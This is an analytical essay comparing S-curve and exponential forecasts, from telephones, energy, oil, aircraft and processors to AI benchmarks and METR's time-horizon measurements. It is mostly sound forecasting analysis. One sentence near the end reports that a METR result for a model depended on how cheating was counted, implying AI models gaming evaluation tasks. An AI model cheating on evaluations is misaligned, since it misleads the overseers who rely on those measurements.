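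Modis regards logistic growth as a natural law that applies wherever something multiplies and competes for a limited resource. When marketers asked him what would happen if a competitor launched a powerful new product, he asked how often that had happened before. The answer was always "many times", so the curve already included such events. This reasoning works well for ordinary surprises, but it assumes that the resource stays the same size.

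In the short run, a false ceiling can do more damage than none. Suppose the true ceiling is 1,000, and after four periods one forecaster assumes that doubling will continue while another fits a ceiling of 100:

| Periods | True value | Continued doubling | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 24 |
| 7 | 114 | 128 | 56 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,024 | 91 |
| 13 | 891 | 8,192 | 99 |
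| 16 | 985 | 65,536 | 100 |

The exponential is more accurate than the S-curve for the first few periods and remains so at period ten, when it is twice the true value and the S-curve is less than a fifth of it. At period 13 both are wrong by a factor of about nine, and after that the exponential is far too high.

An S-curve with too high a ceiling, such as 3,000, would have beaten the exponential in every row. But early fits tend to put the ceiling too low, and *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* criticizes a Wharton team's fit to METR's time horizons for doing so.

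## How S-curve forecasts of other technologies turned out

For more than half a century, forecasters have drawn S-curves for telephones, fuels, lamps and disk drives, so many of their forecasts are old enough to check. Adoption forecasts estimate how many people or countries will take up a product, replacement forecasts estimate how much of a market a new technology will take from an old one, and performance forecasts estimate how good a technology will become.

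Forecasters often know the ceiling on a technology's adoption or replacement beforehand, but they rarely know the ceiling on its performance. METR's time horizons and the ECI measure performance, so forecasts of other technologies' performance are the closest precedent for AI.

### How a product spreads

In *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995), Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam tested how well 17 growth curves forecast the spread of telephones, using 25 data series from 15 countries. They fitted each curve to 20 years of each series and compared its forecasts with the following 10 or 11 years. The ordinary logistic, the Gompertz curve and a "local" logistic did significantly better than more elaborate curves such as the extended logistic. The local logistic starts its forecast from the latest observation instead of from the fitted curve.

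Curves with more parameters can fit past data more closely. But a short data series contains little information about each parameter, and the errors grow the further ahead the forecast goes. Researchers have kept adding detail anyway. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026) surveys versions of the Bass curve that include prices, randomness and successive generations of a product, along with simulations of individual buyers.

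In their 1998 paper *Technological Forecasting*, Meade and Islam asked whether a forecaster could tell which curve to use. They sorted 29 models into three classes by when growth peaks, and tested them on simulated data. They found it easier to identify a class of plausible models than the single best one. Combining the forecasts of several models tended to work better than relying on any one of them, probably because some of their errors cancelled out.

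These tests compared growth curves with one another, so they don't show that S-curves forecast better than exponentials. Telephones were also fairly easy to forecast, with 20 years of data and an obvious limit to how many phones people need. But a logistic curve couldn't have predicted the later decline of landlines, because logistic curves never fall.

In 2021, the energy researcher Aleh Cherp and colleagues fitted S-curves to the growth of wind and solar power in individual countries and looked for countries where growth had stopped accelerating. At its fastest, onshore wind typically added 0.8 percent of a country's total electricity supply each year, and solar added 0.6 percent. At those rates, gaining another 20 percent of the supply would take 25 years for wind and 33 for solar. Countries that started later moved through the early stages faster, but their growth did not peak at a higher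 rate.

A national peak may not be final, though. Germany installed 7 to 8 gigawatts of solar panels a year from 2010 to 2012, then cut its subsidies and installed less than 2 gigawatts a year from 2014 to 2016. By 2016 its total installed capacity looked like an almost complete S-curve. But in 2023 Germany installed about 15 gigawatts, after panels had become much cheaper and the government had raised its targets. The world total combines countries at different stages, so it can keep accelerating after the early adopters level off.

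### When a new technology replaces an old one

Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, proposed the standard formula for replacement. They assumed that once a new technology has won a few percent of a market, it will go on to win the rest, and that its share f grows by rf(1 − f) a year. This is the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and it can be rewritten as

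ln(f / (1 − f)) = r(t − h)

Here t is the date and h is the date when the new technology reaches half the market. The left side is the logarithm of the ratio of the new technology's share to the old one's. It rises in a straight line, so a forecaster can fit a line to a few early points and extend it. Fisher and Pry reported that the formula fitted a wide variety of past substitutions "remarkably well".

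A good fit to completed replacements doesn't show that the formula can recognise one in progress. Suppose a new technology's share rises from 2 to 5 percent in five years. The forecaster can fit a curve that ends at 100 percent, as Fisher and Pry assumed, or one that ends at 30 percent because the new technology suits only some customers:

| Years after reaching 5% | Share if it replaces everything | Share if it stops at 30% |
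|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 11% |
| 10 | 26% | 18% |
| 15 | 47% | 24% |
| 25 | 86% | 29% |

After five more years, the two forecasts are still only a percentage point apart. The size of the market sets the highest possible ceiling, but the new technology may level off well below it. Fisher and Pry took their examples from substitutions that were already partly finished, which makes complete replacement look more certain than it was at the time.

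*Technological forecasting models and their applications in capital recovery*, a dissertation on predicting the useful life of equipment, found that a curve's fit to past data was a poor guide to the accuracy of its forecasts. It recommended considering the Gompertz curve and one based on the normal distribution as well as Fisher and Pry's. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms was good enough early on, but once the new technology had a larger share, fitting the curve to the shares themselves gave better forecasts.

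The most ambitious replacement forecasts concerned the world's energy. In the 1970s, the physicist Cesare Marchetti and his colleagues at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria treated wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power as technologies competing for one market. They extended Fisher and Pry's formula from two competitors to several, and the extended formula fit more than a century of market shares well. The data were too coarse to distinguish the logistic from other curves, so Marchetti's group kept the logistic for its simplicity.

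Marchetti's curves fit past data much better than they forecast later energy use. They showed coal's share of the world's energy shrinking to very little and natural gas becoming the leading fuel. Instead, coal's share stopped falling in the 1970s and rose again after 2000, as China industrialised using its own coal. Coal still supplies roughly a quarter of the world's energy, more than gas does.

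Forecasters expected nuclear power to become the next dominant energy source. Peterka's 1977 *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, a mathematical version of the same approach, used it as an example of how to forecast a new technology from its estimated costs when market data is scarce. Nuclear power reached about 17 percent of the world's electricity in the mid-1990s and has since fallen to about 9 percent. Public opposition and rising construction costs kept it far from fully replacing other sources.

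Some researchers noticed the weakness at the time. Spinrad wrote in *A Generalized Model for Market Substitution* (1979) that substitution was well established but its theoretical basis was "not well established". The curves described what had happened when each new fuel was cheaper or more convenient than the last. They gave no reason to expect that the next fuel would have the same advantages, or that every country would have access to it.

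### How performance improves

The usual explanation for an S-curve in performance is that a technology improves slowly at first because engineers have yet to solve its basic problems. Progress then attracts researchers and money, and improvement speeds up. It slows again when the technology approaches a physical limit or companies invest in something else.

When Clayton Christensen studied the disk-drive industry in 1992, he found that individual components followed S-curves, but the curves flattened at different levels in different companies. Some firms got much better performance out of an old component than rivals that had already switched to its successor. A company that forecast a ceiling might therefore cut its research, then mistake the resulting lack of progress for evidence that the technology had reached its limit.

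His second paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992), considered changes to the design of the whole drive. New companies had an advantage over established ones with new designs, but not with new components. Smaller drives initially stored less than the larger drives they later displaced, but makers of smaller computers wanted them, and they improved until they could compete in the older market too. A series of S-curves measuring only capacity would have made the smaller drives look like a step backwards and left out why customers bought them.

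*Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) also treats the S-curve as a product of companies' choices rather than a fixed property of the technology. If so, fitting a curve to performance means forecasting both where companies will invest and what engineers can achieve.

Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis questioned whether a single S-curve was the normal pattern. In a 2005 study of 14 technologies in four markets, they found long periods without improvement followed by sudden jumps. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012), they and two colleagues compared forecasting methods on 25 technologies in six markets, from lamps and car batteries to printers and computer memory. They measured each technology by its most important feature, such as light per watt or storage per square inch, using the best product on sale each year.

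They fitted each method to all but the last five years and then compared its forecasts with those years. Every forecast started from the last known value, which generally made the curves more accurate. Among the methods they tried were:

| Method | Median error (logarithms) | Typical error as a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.45 | 1.57 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 1.36 |
| Bass | 0.28 | 1.32 |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 1.31 |
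| No change for five years | 0.24 | 1.27 |
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 1.22 |

The last column assumes natural logarithms, which the paper uses for its growth rates. All three S-curves beat the exponential, but a forecast of no improvement beat the S-curves. The best product on sale rarely gets worse. Unless it does, an exponential can be less accurate than a no-change forecast only by predicting more than twice the actual improvement, measured in logarithms. So the exponentials probably predicted too much improvement more often than too little.

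Step And Wait, the researchers' own method, predicts how long a technology will go without improving and how large the next jump will be. It uses the technology's history and the typical waits and jumps of the other technologies. It estimates that incandescent lamps improved about once every 20 years on average, and magnetic storage about once every 15 months.

The researchers then gave the methods more information, including when each technology appeared, how many competitors it had and how often it had improved before. The median error fell to 0.13 for Step And Wait and to 0.30 for the exponential. The logistic S-curve's error rose slightly to 0.31, so it lost its advantage over the exponential. All eight methods forecast some technologies poorly. For light-emitting diodes, none came closer than about a factor of three on average.

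This is the most direct comparison between S-curves and exponentials, but its data favour a method that predicts steps. A record of the best product on sale always moves in steps, even if laboratories improve the technology smoothly. Five years is also a short test for a technology that improves every 20 years. And the researchers invented the winning method, although they held back the test data from it.

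The results of Sood and colleagues also count against famous exponentials such as Kryder's law, which holds that the amount of data stored on a given area of a hard disk doubles about every 13 months. They found that magnetic storage had taken 28 months to double over the period they studied, which began in 1937. Over a decade, doubling every 13 months gives a 600-fold improvement, compared with about 20-fold at 28 months. Progress in storage had sped up and slowed down, so the rate in its best years did not predict the rate in other years well.

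### American oil

In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert made the best-known forecast of a peak when he estimated when American oil production would stop growing. His method resembled the fit to Microsoft's total revenue in the previous section. In his model, annual production rises to a peak and then falls, and the area under the curve equals all the oil the country will ever produce. He took that total from estimates of the country's recoverable oil rather than from past production.

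The peak would come around 1965 if the total were 150 billion barrels, and around 1970 if it were 200 billion. A third more oil delayed the peak by only five years, so the date did not depend much on the exact total.

American production did peak in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day. That was about 17 percent above the peak on his more generous curve, but the date was right. Production then fell for most of the next four decades, and by 2008 it was down to 5 million barrels a day.

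Then companies learned to combine horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which releases oil trapped in shale. Production passed the 1970 record in 2018 and reached about 13 million barrels a day in 2024. The country has produced well over 200 billion barrels even without Alaska, so Hubbert's larger total was too low as well. He had estimated the amount of oil that companies could recover with the methods and prices he could foresee, and both changed.

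Hubbert's forecast for world oil production failed earlier than his forecast for the United States. He expected global production to peak around 2000 at about 12.5 billion barrels a year, but the world produced about twice that much in 2000, and production kept growing. He had a long production record and detailed geological surveys for the United States, while much of the world's oil was still undiscovered.

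### Solar panels and birth rates

Forecasts can also fail because they expect growth to level off immediately. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts how scenarios in the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly showed solar installations levelling off soon after publication, while actual installations kept growing.

The world installed about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2010 and more than 400 in 2023. Total capacity at the end of 2023 was well over 1,000 gigawatts, but it would have been about 260 if annual installations had stayed at their 2010 level. Growth was less regular than the essay suggests, since installations barely rose in 2012 and 2018, but it picked up again each time.

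For its main scenarios, the IEA calculated what would follow from a set of government policies. It didn't fit S-curves to past installations, though people often cite this as a failure of S-curves. If governments later adopted more generous policies, installations could exceed the scenario even if the calculation was right. The agency also warned readers not to treat its scenarios as forecasts.

That defence covers only part of the error. Policies can turn out less generous than expected as well as more generous, yet the scenarios were too low year after year. They also underestimated how quickly panel prices would fall, and falling prices made it easier for governments to support solar. The solar record is therefore strong evidence against assuming that growth is about to stop, but weak evidence about how well fitted curves with a ceiling predict growth. Cherp and colleagues' national curves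 are more relevant to that question, and Germany's recovery shows how those can mislead too.

United Nations fertility projections have a similar record. Birth rates keep falling after the projections level off. In the mid-2010s, the UN projected that South Korea's birth rate would slowly recover from about 1.3 children per woman. The rate instead fell below 1 in 2018 and reached 0.72 in 2023, before rising a little.

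Unlike the IEA, the UN uses S-shaped curves. Since 2010 its model has combined two logistic curves to describe how quickly fertility falls as families get smaller. Once fertility in the model is very low, it can drift back up towards a long-run average, based on countries where birth rates had already recovered. South Korea did not follow their pattern, so the error came mainly from the level at which the UN expected the decline to end, which it had based on other countries.

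Extending the decline in a straight line would not have worked for long either. South Korea's fertility rate fell from 1.24 in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023, and a line through those two points reaches zero in 2034. The decline had to slow at some point, but neither the UN's curve nor the straight line gave a good estimate of when.

### Aircraft and processors

The world airspeed record grew quickly for decades and then stopped:

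| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Record (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Deperdussin monoplane | piston | 204 |
| 1923 | Curtiss racer | piston | 430 |
| 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | piston | 709 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | piston | 755 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | jet | 976 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | jet | 1,822 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | jet | 3,332 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | jet | 3,530 |

Someone who fitted an S-curve to the air speed record in 1939 would have had good reason to expect a ceiling not far above that year's 755 km/h. The record had doubled between 1913 and 1923 but had risen only 6 percent in the last five years. Propellers also lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, which offered a physical explanation for the slowdown. The forecast would have been nearly right for propeller aircraft, whose record stood for 30 years, but jets, which don't need propellers,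 would have made it wrong for aircraft in general within six years.

A forecaster who had learned from that mistake might have expected exponential growth to continue in 1965. The airspeed record had grown 3.4-fold over the previous 20 years. At that rate, it would have reached 6,500 km/h by 1976, almost twice the speed of the SR-71, and would be about 140,000 km/h by 2026, more than three times the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity.

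*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes the halt in the air speed record to the limit of the fastest jet engines, around 3,500 km/h, and to a lack of sufficient economic reason or regulatory support to develop a faster kind of aircraft. The ceiling applied only to jet aircraft and depended on what governments would pay for. The X-15, a rocket plane launched in mid-air from a bomber, reached more than 7,200 km/h in 1967, but it did not count towards the same record.

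Engineers call this pattern a series of S-curves. Each technology levels off and another takes over, so the field can keep improving roughly exponentially as long as successors arrive in time. A new technology doesn't always keep its first lead. Sood and colleagues report that liquid-crystal monitors first passed cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, fell behind again when tubes improved, and passed them for good in 2001. Sony had continued investing in tubes and later needed a joint venture with Samsung to make liquid-crystal displays.

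Processor clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes each second, also grew exponentially until that growth ended abruptly. Intel's fastest desktop chips went from 60 million steps a second (60 megahertz) in 1993 to 1 gigahertz in 2000, doubling about every 21 months. At that rate they would have reached 56 gigahertz by 2010. Intel reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004 and cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz version the same year. Two decades later, its fastest desktop chips reached only about 6 gigahertz in short bursts.

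Heat caused the slowdown. For years, each generation of smaller transistors had also run on a lower voltage, so chips could run faster without getting much hotter. When manufacturers could no longer lower the voltage enough, faster chips became too hot to cool cheaply. This is an example of the late damping described in the previous section, because heat had hardly limited chip speeds in the earlier data.

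Computers kept improving after clock speed stopped rising, because manufacturers kept fitting more transistors on each chip and used them to build several processors side by side. An exponential forecast of clock speed would have been far too high, but a forecaster who used clock speed to measure computing power would have greatly underestimated later progress.

### What the accurate forecasts shared

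Most of the accurate forecasts took their ceiling from information other than the curve. Hubbert used estimates of recoverable oil, and the limit on propeller aircraft came from the physics of propellers. Telephone forecasters could count the population, although they also had decades of data. The outside information also had to remain true for as long as the forecast lasted, and for Marchetti and the UN it did not.

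These forecasts also each concerned a narrow technology. Propellers, conventional American oil fields and processor clock speeds all levelled off, but flight, oil production and computing kept advancing by other means. An S-curve can forecast one method well but miss later progress in what people use it for, because the old method's record doesn't show when a replacement will arrive. Investors and governments usually care more about that broader progress.

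In the tests on held-out data, simple curves and forecasts that started from the latest reading did well. Information from similar cases also helped. When Sood and colleagues fitted the exponential and the S-curves to each technology alone, their forecasts were generally worse than when they used data from all 25 technologies. A forecaster who has only one series, and no similar technology that has already matured, can't improve a forecast this way.

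## S-curves fitted to AI progress

No technology much like AI has already matured, so forecasters cannot use an earlier technology's ceiling to estimate AI's. An S-curve can still work for benchmark scores, which have a known maximum, and for single training runs, where researchers can repeat the same kind of measurement many times under the same conditions. The time horizon, which people argue about most, has no known ceiling, and researchers cannot measure it repeatedly in this way.

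### Scores on a single test

Nobody can score more than 100 percent on a benchmark, so a forecaster knows the highest possible ceiling before seeing any data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) relies on this to build an index of mathematical ability from several tests. It models the probability that a language model answers a question correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

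Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. The ECI uses the same kind of curve for whole benchmarks.

On real tests, guessing often scores above 0 percent and the best attainable score is often below 100 percent. For WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code, Epoch AI subtracted the guessing score from each model's score and divided the result by the gap between the guessing score and the best attainable score. Suppose a test has four options per question, so guessing scores 25 percent, and faulty questions limit the best attainable score to 95 percent. A raw score of 60 percent then becomes (60 − 25) / (95 − 25), or 50 percent, which is halfway up the curve.

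This kind of curve is useful for converting a model's ability into an expected score, but the forecaster still has to predict the ability. It also can't show how the model will do on a harder test that nobody has written yet.

### Predicting a training run

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted a sigmoid to the progress of reinforcement learning within a single run. Their formula is

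R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of compute, R0 is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The curve is logistic when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. In one comparison, B was about 2 for the best recipe. With B at 2, a model has made 20 percent of its total gain at half of M, 50 percent at M, 80 percent at twice M and 94 percent at four times M.

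In the largest test, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict performance over the rest. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they used the first 16,000 GPU-hours to predict performance up to 45,000. They describe both predictions as close to the results. When they repeated a smaller run three times, the fitted ceiling varied by about 0.02, compared with a ceiling of 0.61. This variation measures how repeatable the ceiling is, not how accurate the predictions were.

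These were unusually good conditions for fitting a curve. The model, problems and training method stayed the same throughout each run, and the researchers controlled the compute. Every 100 steps, they tested the model on 1,000 held-out problems and averaged the results over 16 attempts at each problem. They excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours because the fits were more stable without them.

However, the ceiling applied to only one training recipe. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers also raised it, and the larger model outperformed the smaller one while using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. Someone who fitted a curve to the low-precision run could have correctly predicted that run's final performance but underestimated what reinforcement learning could achieve.

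Even for a single training recipe, the data may not show a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the plateau usually appears only late in training, after far more compute than most researchers can afford. Before that, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as the sigmoid, and a straight line has no ceiling. Both kinds of curve predicted mathematics results reliably up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but were less reliable on coding and planning. OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for o3 as for o1, so a forecast that holds for one doubling doesn't cover a jump that large between model generations.

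### The time-horizon record

METR also uses logistic curves, but to measure each model rather than to forecast progress. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. This calculation doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't build in any trend that METR observes over time.

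In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and estimated how fast time horizons had been doubling on both versions:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

The 2019 figure for the new suite includes old measurements of the earliest models. The choice of starting year greatly affects a forecast. In one year, a 12-hour time horizon would grow to about 44 hours at the slowest rate in the last column and to more than 200 hours at the fastest.

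The individual measurements are also rough. The new suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. The lengths of the rest were estimates. *How to game the METR plot* shows how a few tasks can change the result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60 percent of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet METR put its time horizon at 59 minutes, because the model failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down.

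In a March note, METR (2026) examined how much such choices affected the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model by this measure. Its time horizon was 11 hours and 59 minutes on all tasks and 7 hours and 11 minutes on those METR had kept private. Changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its time horizon to nine hours. Failing a few very easy tasks makes the fitted logistic curve shallower, so it crosses 50 percent at a longer task length. METR had also just corrected a mistake that had inflated recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent.

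According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that tracks the measurements, METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to the trend itself because it had seen no sign of a slowdown and so could not have estimated a ceiling reliably.

### A sigmoid through 15 models

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, disputed the claim that there was no sign of a slowdown. METR had said in its original paper that a sigmoid fitted to its data would have an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to newer data and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out. They used the 15 models that METR classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025).

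The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. With time horizons in minutes, as in METR's data, that means a typical error of about 5 minutes instead of 18.

The comparison gives the sigmoid an advantage, because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise exactly this error, while METR's exponential minimises the error in logarithms. Errors in minutes depend almost entirely on the newest models. For example, a sigmoid with its inflection on that date and a ceiling of 200 minutes that passes through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes would put GPT-4's time horizon at about six seconds, when METR had measured 5.4 minutes. That is an error of only about five minutes, but the sigmoid's value is too low by a factor of about 50.

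Their second model treats a language model's capability as a product of two parts:

time horizon = g1 × base × (1 + g2 × reasoning)

The base part represents pretraining and other ordinary training. The reasoning part is zero for models that developers did not train to reason. Each part follows its own sigmoid, and g1 and g2 set how much each contributes. In the fitted model, base ability reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning ability was forecast to reach its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

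Ge and colleagues also tried exponentials for the two parts, and the error rose from 204 to 2,875. The exponential version can reproduce METR's curve, which has an error of 340, if its reasoning part is made negligible. It did much worse than that because they fitted it to the results of individual tasks but scored it on time horizons. The errors therefore don't show which shape is right.

The paper acknowledges most of this, including that its errors are measured on the same data used to fit its models, that those models have more parameters than METR's, and that curves fitted in different ways can't be compared fairly. It adds that nobody has validated the assumption that the two parts multiply, and that two parts are probably too few. Its stated aim is to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and it calls continued exponential growth plausible.

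*Position*, the version listed for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, replaces the question in the earlier title with a statement that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. Its abstract still says the inflection point has passed and calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

### The ceiling and the models that passed it

The paper doesn't state where its first sigmoid levels off, but a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. On METR's old suite, o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, released that July, had one of 109. The fitted curve was therefore probably at about 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June, which puts the ceiling at around 200 minutes.

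One model had already passed that level. In December 2025, seven weeks before the paper appeared, METR published a time horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models. The measurement used the old suite, so it is directly comparable. But its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so it didn't rule out a ceiling of 200 minutes.

Later results were much further above it:

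| | Time horizon | Multiple of a 200-minute ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, old suite | 289 minutes | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, private tasks only | 431 minutes | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, all tasks | 719 minutes | 3.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 960 minutes | at least 4.8 |

The last three rows come from the new suite, which tended to give recent models longer time horizons. Among the models METR measured on both suites, GPT-5 had the largest increase, at 55 percent. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives 310 minutes, still well below Opus 4.6's time horizon even on private tasks alone. METR also found that other reasonable ways of fitting a model's success rate could reduce recent time horizons by up to 35 percent. Applying that full reduction to the private-task figure would lower Opus 4.6 to about 280 minutes, just under the adjusted ceiling. Opus 4.6 therefore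 falls below the ceiling only if all three adjustments are combined, and Mythos Preview would probably exceed it even then.

METR's long-run exponential was also too low. Doubling every 196 days from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes in November 2025 gives about 230 minutes by early February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The curve would not have reached 12 hours until the end of 2026. Adjusting for the new suite would shrink this error but not remove it. The exponential therefore predicted the result several months late, while the sigmoid ruled it out.

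The two-part model is harder to judge because it forecast a slowdown only from the middle of 2026. METR's June measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't help, because the result depends on how METR counted cheating. In November, METR replaced its time horizon chart with one that includes much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. This is evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, but only a few months of data come after the predicted turning point.

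### Growth that needs new sources

The paper's more lasting claim is that exponential growth continues only while new sources of improvement keep arriving. The airspeed record followed this pattern, as jets took over when propellers reached their limit.

Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for a product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each sigmoid levels off, and stops growing after the last one does. This simplified version includes every sigmoid from the start, so percentage growth can only fall. In METR's record, however, percentage growth rises after 2024. The two-part model can allow for that rise because its reasoning part starts only with o1, the first model trained to reason.

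A forecaster therefore has to judge whether developers will find another improvement as large as reasoning, and Ge and colleagues say that only someone who knows the field can do that. If growth continues, someone who expected a plateau can always say that a new source of improvement arrived. So the prediction of a plateau is testable only if the forecaster names the sources and their limits in advance, as the paper did for base models and reasoning.

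### How the axis sets the shape

The argument over exponentials and S-curves also assumes that minutes are the right unit for capability. The same measurements look very different in minutes and in doublings:

| Model | Time horizon (minutes) | Minutes gained | Doublings gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 57 | 4.1 |
| o3 | 121 | 61 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 93 | 0.8 |
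| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 106 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 | 399 | 1.2 |

These values come from the new suite, and all but the last predate METR's March correction. Measured in minutes, Opus 4.6's improvement over its predecessor was larger than the predecessor's improvement over having no AI. Few people who used both models would describe the update that way. Measured in doublings, the same step is a little over one of the nearly eight since GPT-4, which seems closer to a good but ordinary year of progress.

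The ECI gives a picture much like the second one. It rates Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150, a rise of about 18 points a year. Ho and colleagues found that a fixed step on a capability scale of this kind roughly multiplies the time horizon by a fixed amount, so a straight line on the ECI and an exponential in time horizons can describe the same progress.

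Small improvements in an agent's reliability tend to greatly increase the length of the tasks it can finish. An agent that completes each step with 99 percent reliability and cannot correct its mistakes has a 50 percent chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9 percent reliability, less than one percentage point higher, it has the same chance of finishing a task ten times as long. Ge and colleagues cite a 2025 study which showed that diminishing gains in accuracy per step can produce exponential growth in task length. The time people need also increases as problems get harder. A mathematics problem that takes a doctoral student an hour might take a first-year student weeks, though few would call the doctoral student hundreds of times better at mathematics.

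The ECI's units depend on the assumption that accuracy on every benchmark follows a logistic curve. A somewhat different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well but put different distances between the models. Human intelligence tests have the same problem, since nobody can show that the difference between IQs of 100 and 115 is as large as the difference between 130 and 145. More tests would make the scores more precise, but they wouldn't show how much ability each extra point represents.

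In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested whether each doubling of a time horizon is equally hard for AI. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a person needs to do it. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve, estimated from all the systems together. Their method predicted results on held-out groups of related tasks better than METR's did on all 12 scores they used.

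The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so in that range longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They were surprised to find that METR's published values almost exactly match their own direct estimates of ability once both are on the same scale. Their corrected time horizons match those estimates less closely. METR's chart may therefore show ability on these tasks fairly accurately, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

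The flat stretch matters for forecasts because difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest old tasks. If tasks of 50 to 500 hours were all equally hard for AI, time horizons could jump even if models improved little. If difficulty rose steeply over that range, time horizons could stall even as models kept improving.

An inflection point also moves, or disappears, when the axis changes. Plotted in minutes, a logistic curve speeds up until it reaches half its ceiling, then slows down. Plotted in doublings, the same curve slows down from the start, and its growth rate has fallen to half its initial value by the time it reaches half its ceiling. The inflection date of 6 June 2025 therefore applies only to the curve plotted in minutes. Changing the scale doesn't reorder the models, so we can safely say that newer models are better. But whether progress is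 speeding up or slowing down depends on the scale, so anyone who claims either has to justify their choice of scale.

### Whether progress has sped up

Epoch AI tested for acceleration on four scales: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, its own mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the older models, predicted the later ones, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their error over the following six months.

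On three of the four scales, progress was faster than a single straight line from 2023 would predict. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, generally gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. This is consistent with a new source of growth, but several other accelerating curves predicted progress almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the exact rate.

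WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on such tasks. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace is hard to detect.

The three scales that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. They may also share a distortion. Around 2024, the tests that best distinguished new models shifted from short questions to problems with many steps, which reasoning models are trained to solve. If scores on the newer tests rise more for a given improvement in models, every index built from them would bend upwards at about the same time, and agreement between the scales would be weaker evidence than it appears. Because none of the eight curves had a ceiling, the analysis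 could compare steady progress with faster progress but could not estimate how far away a plateau might be.

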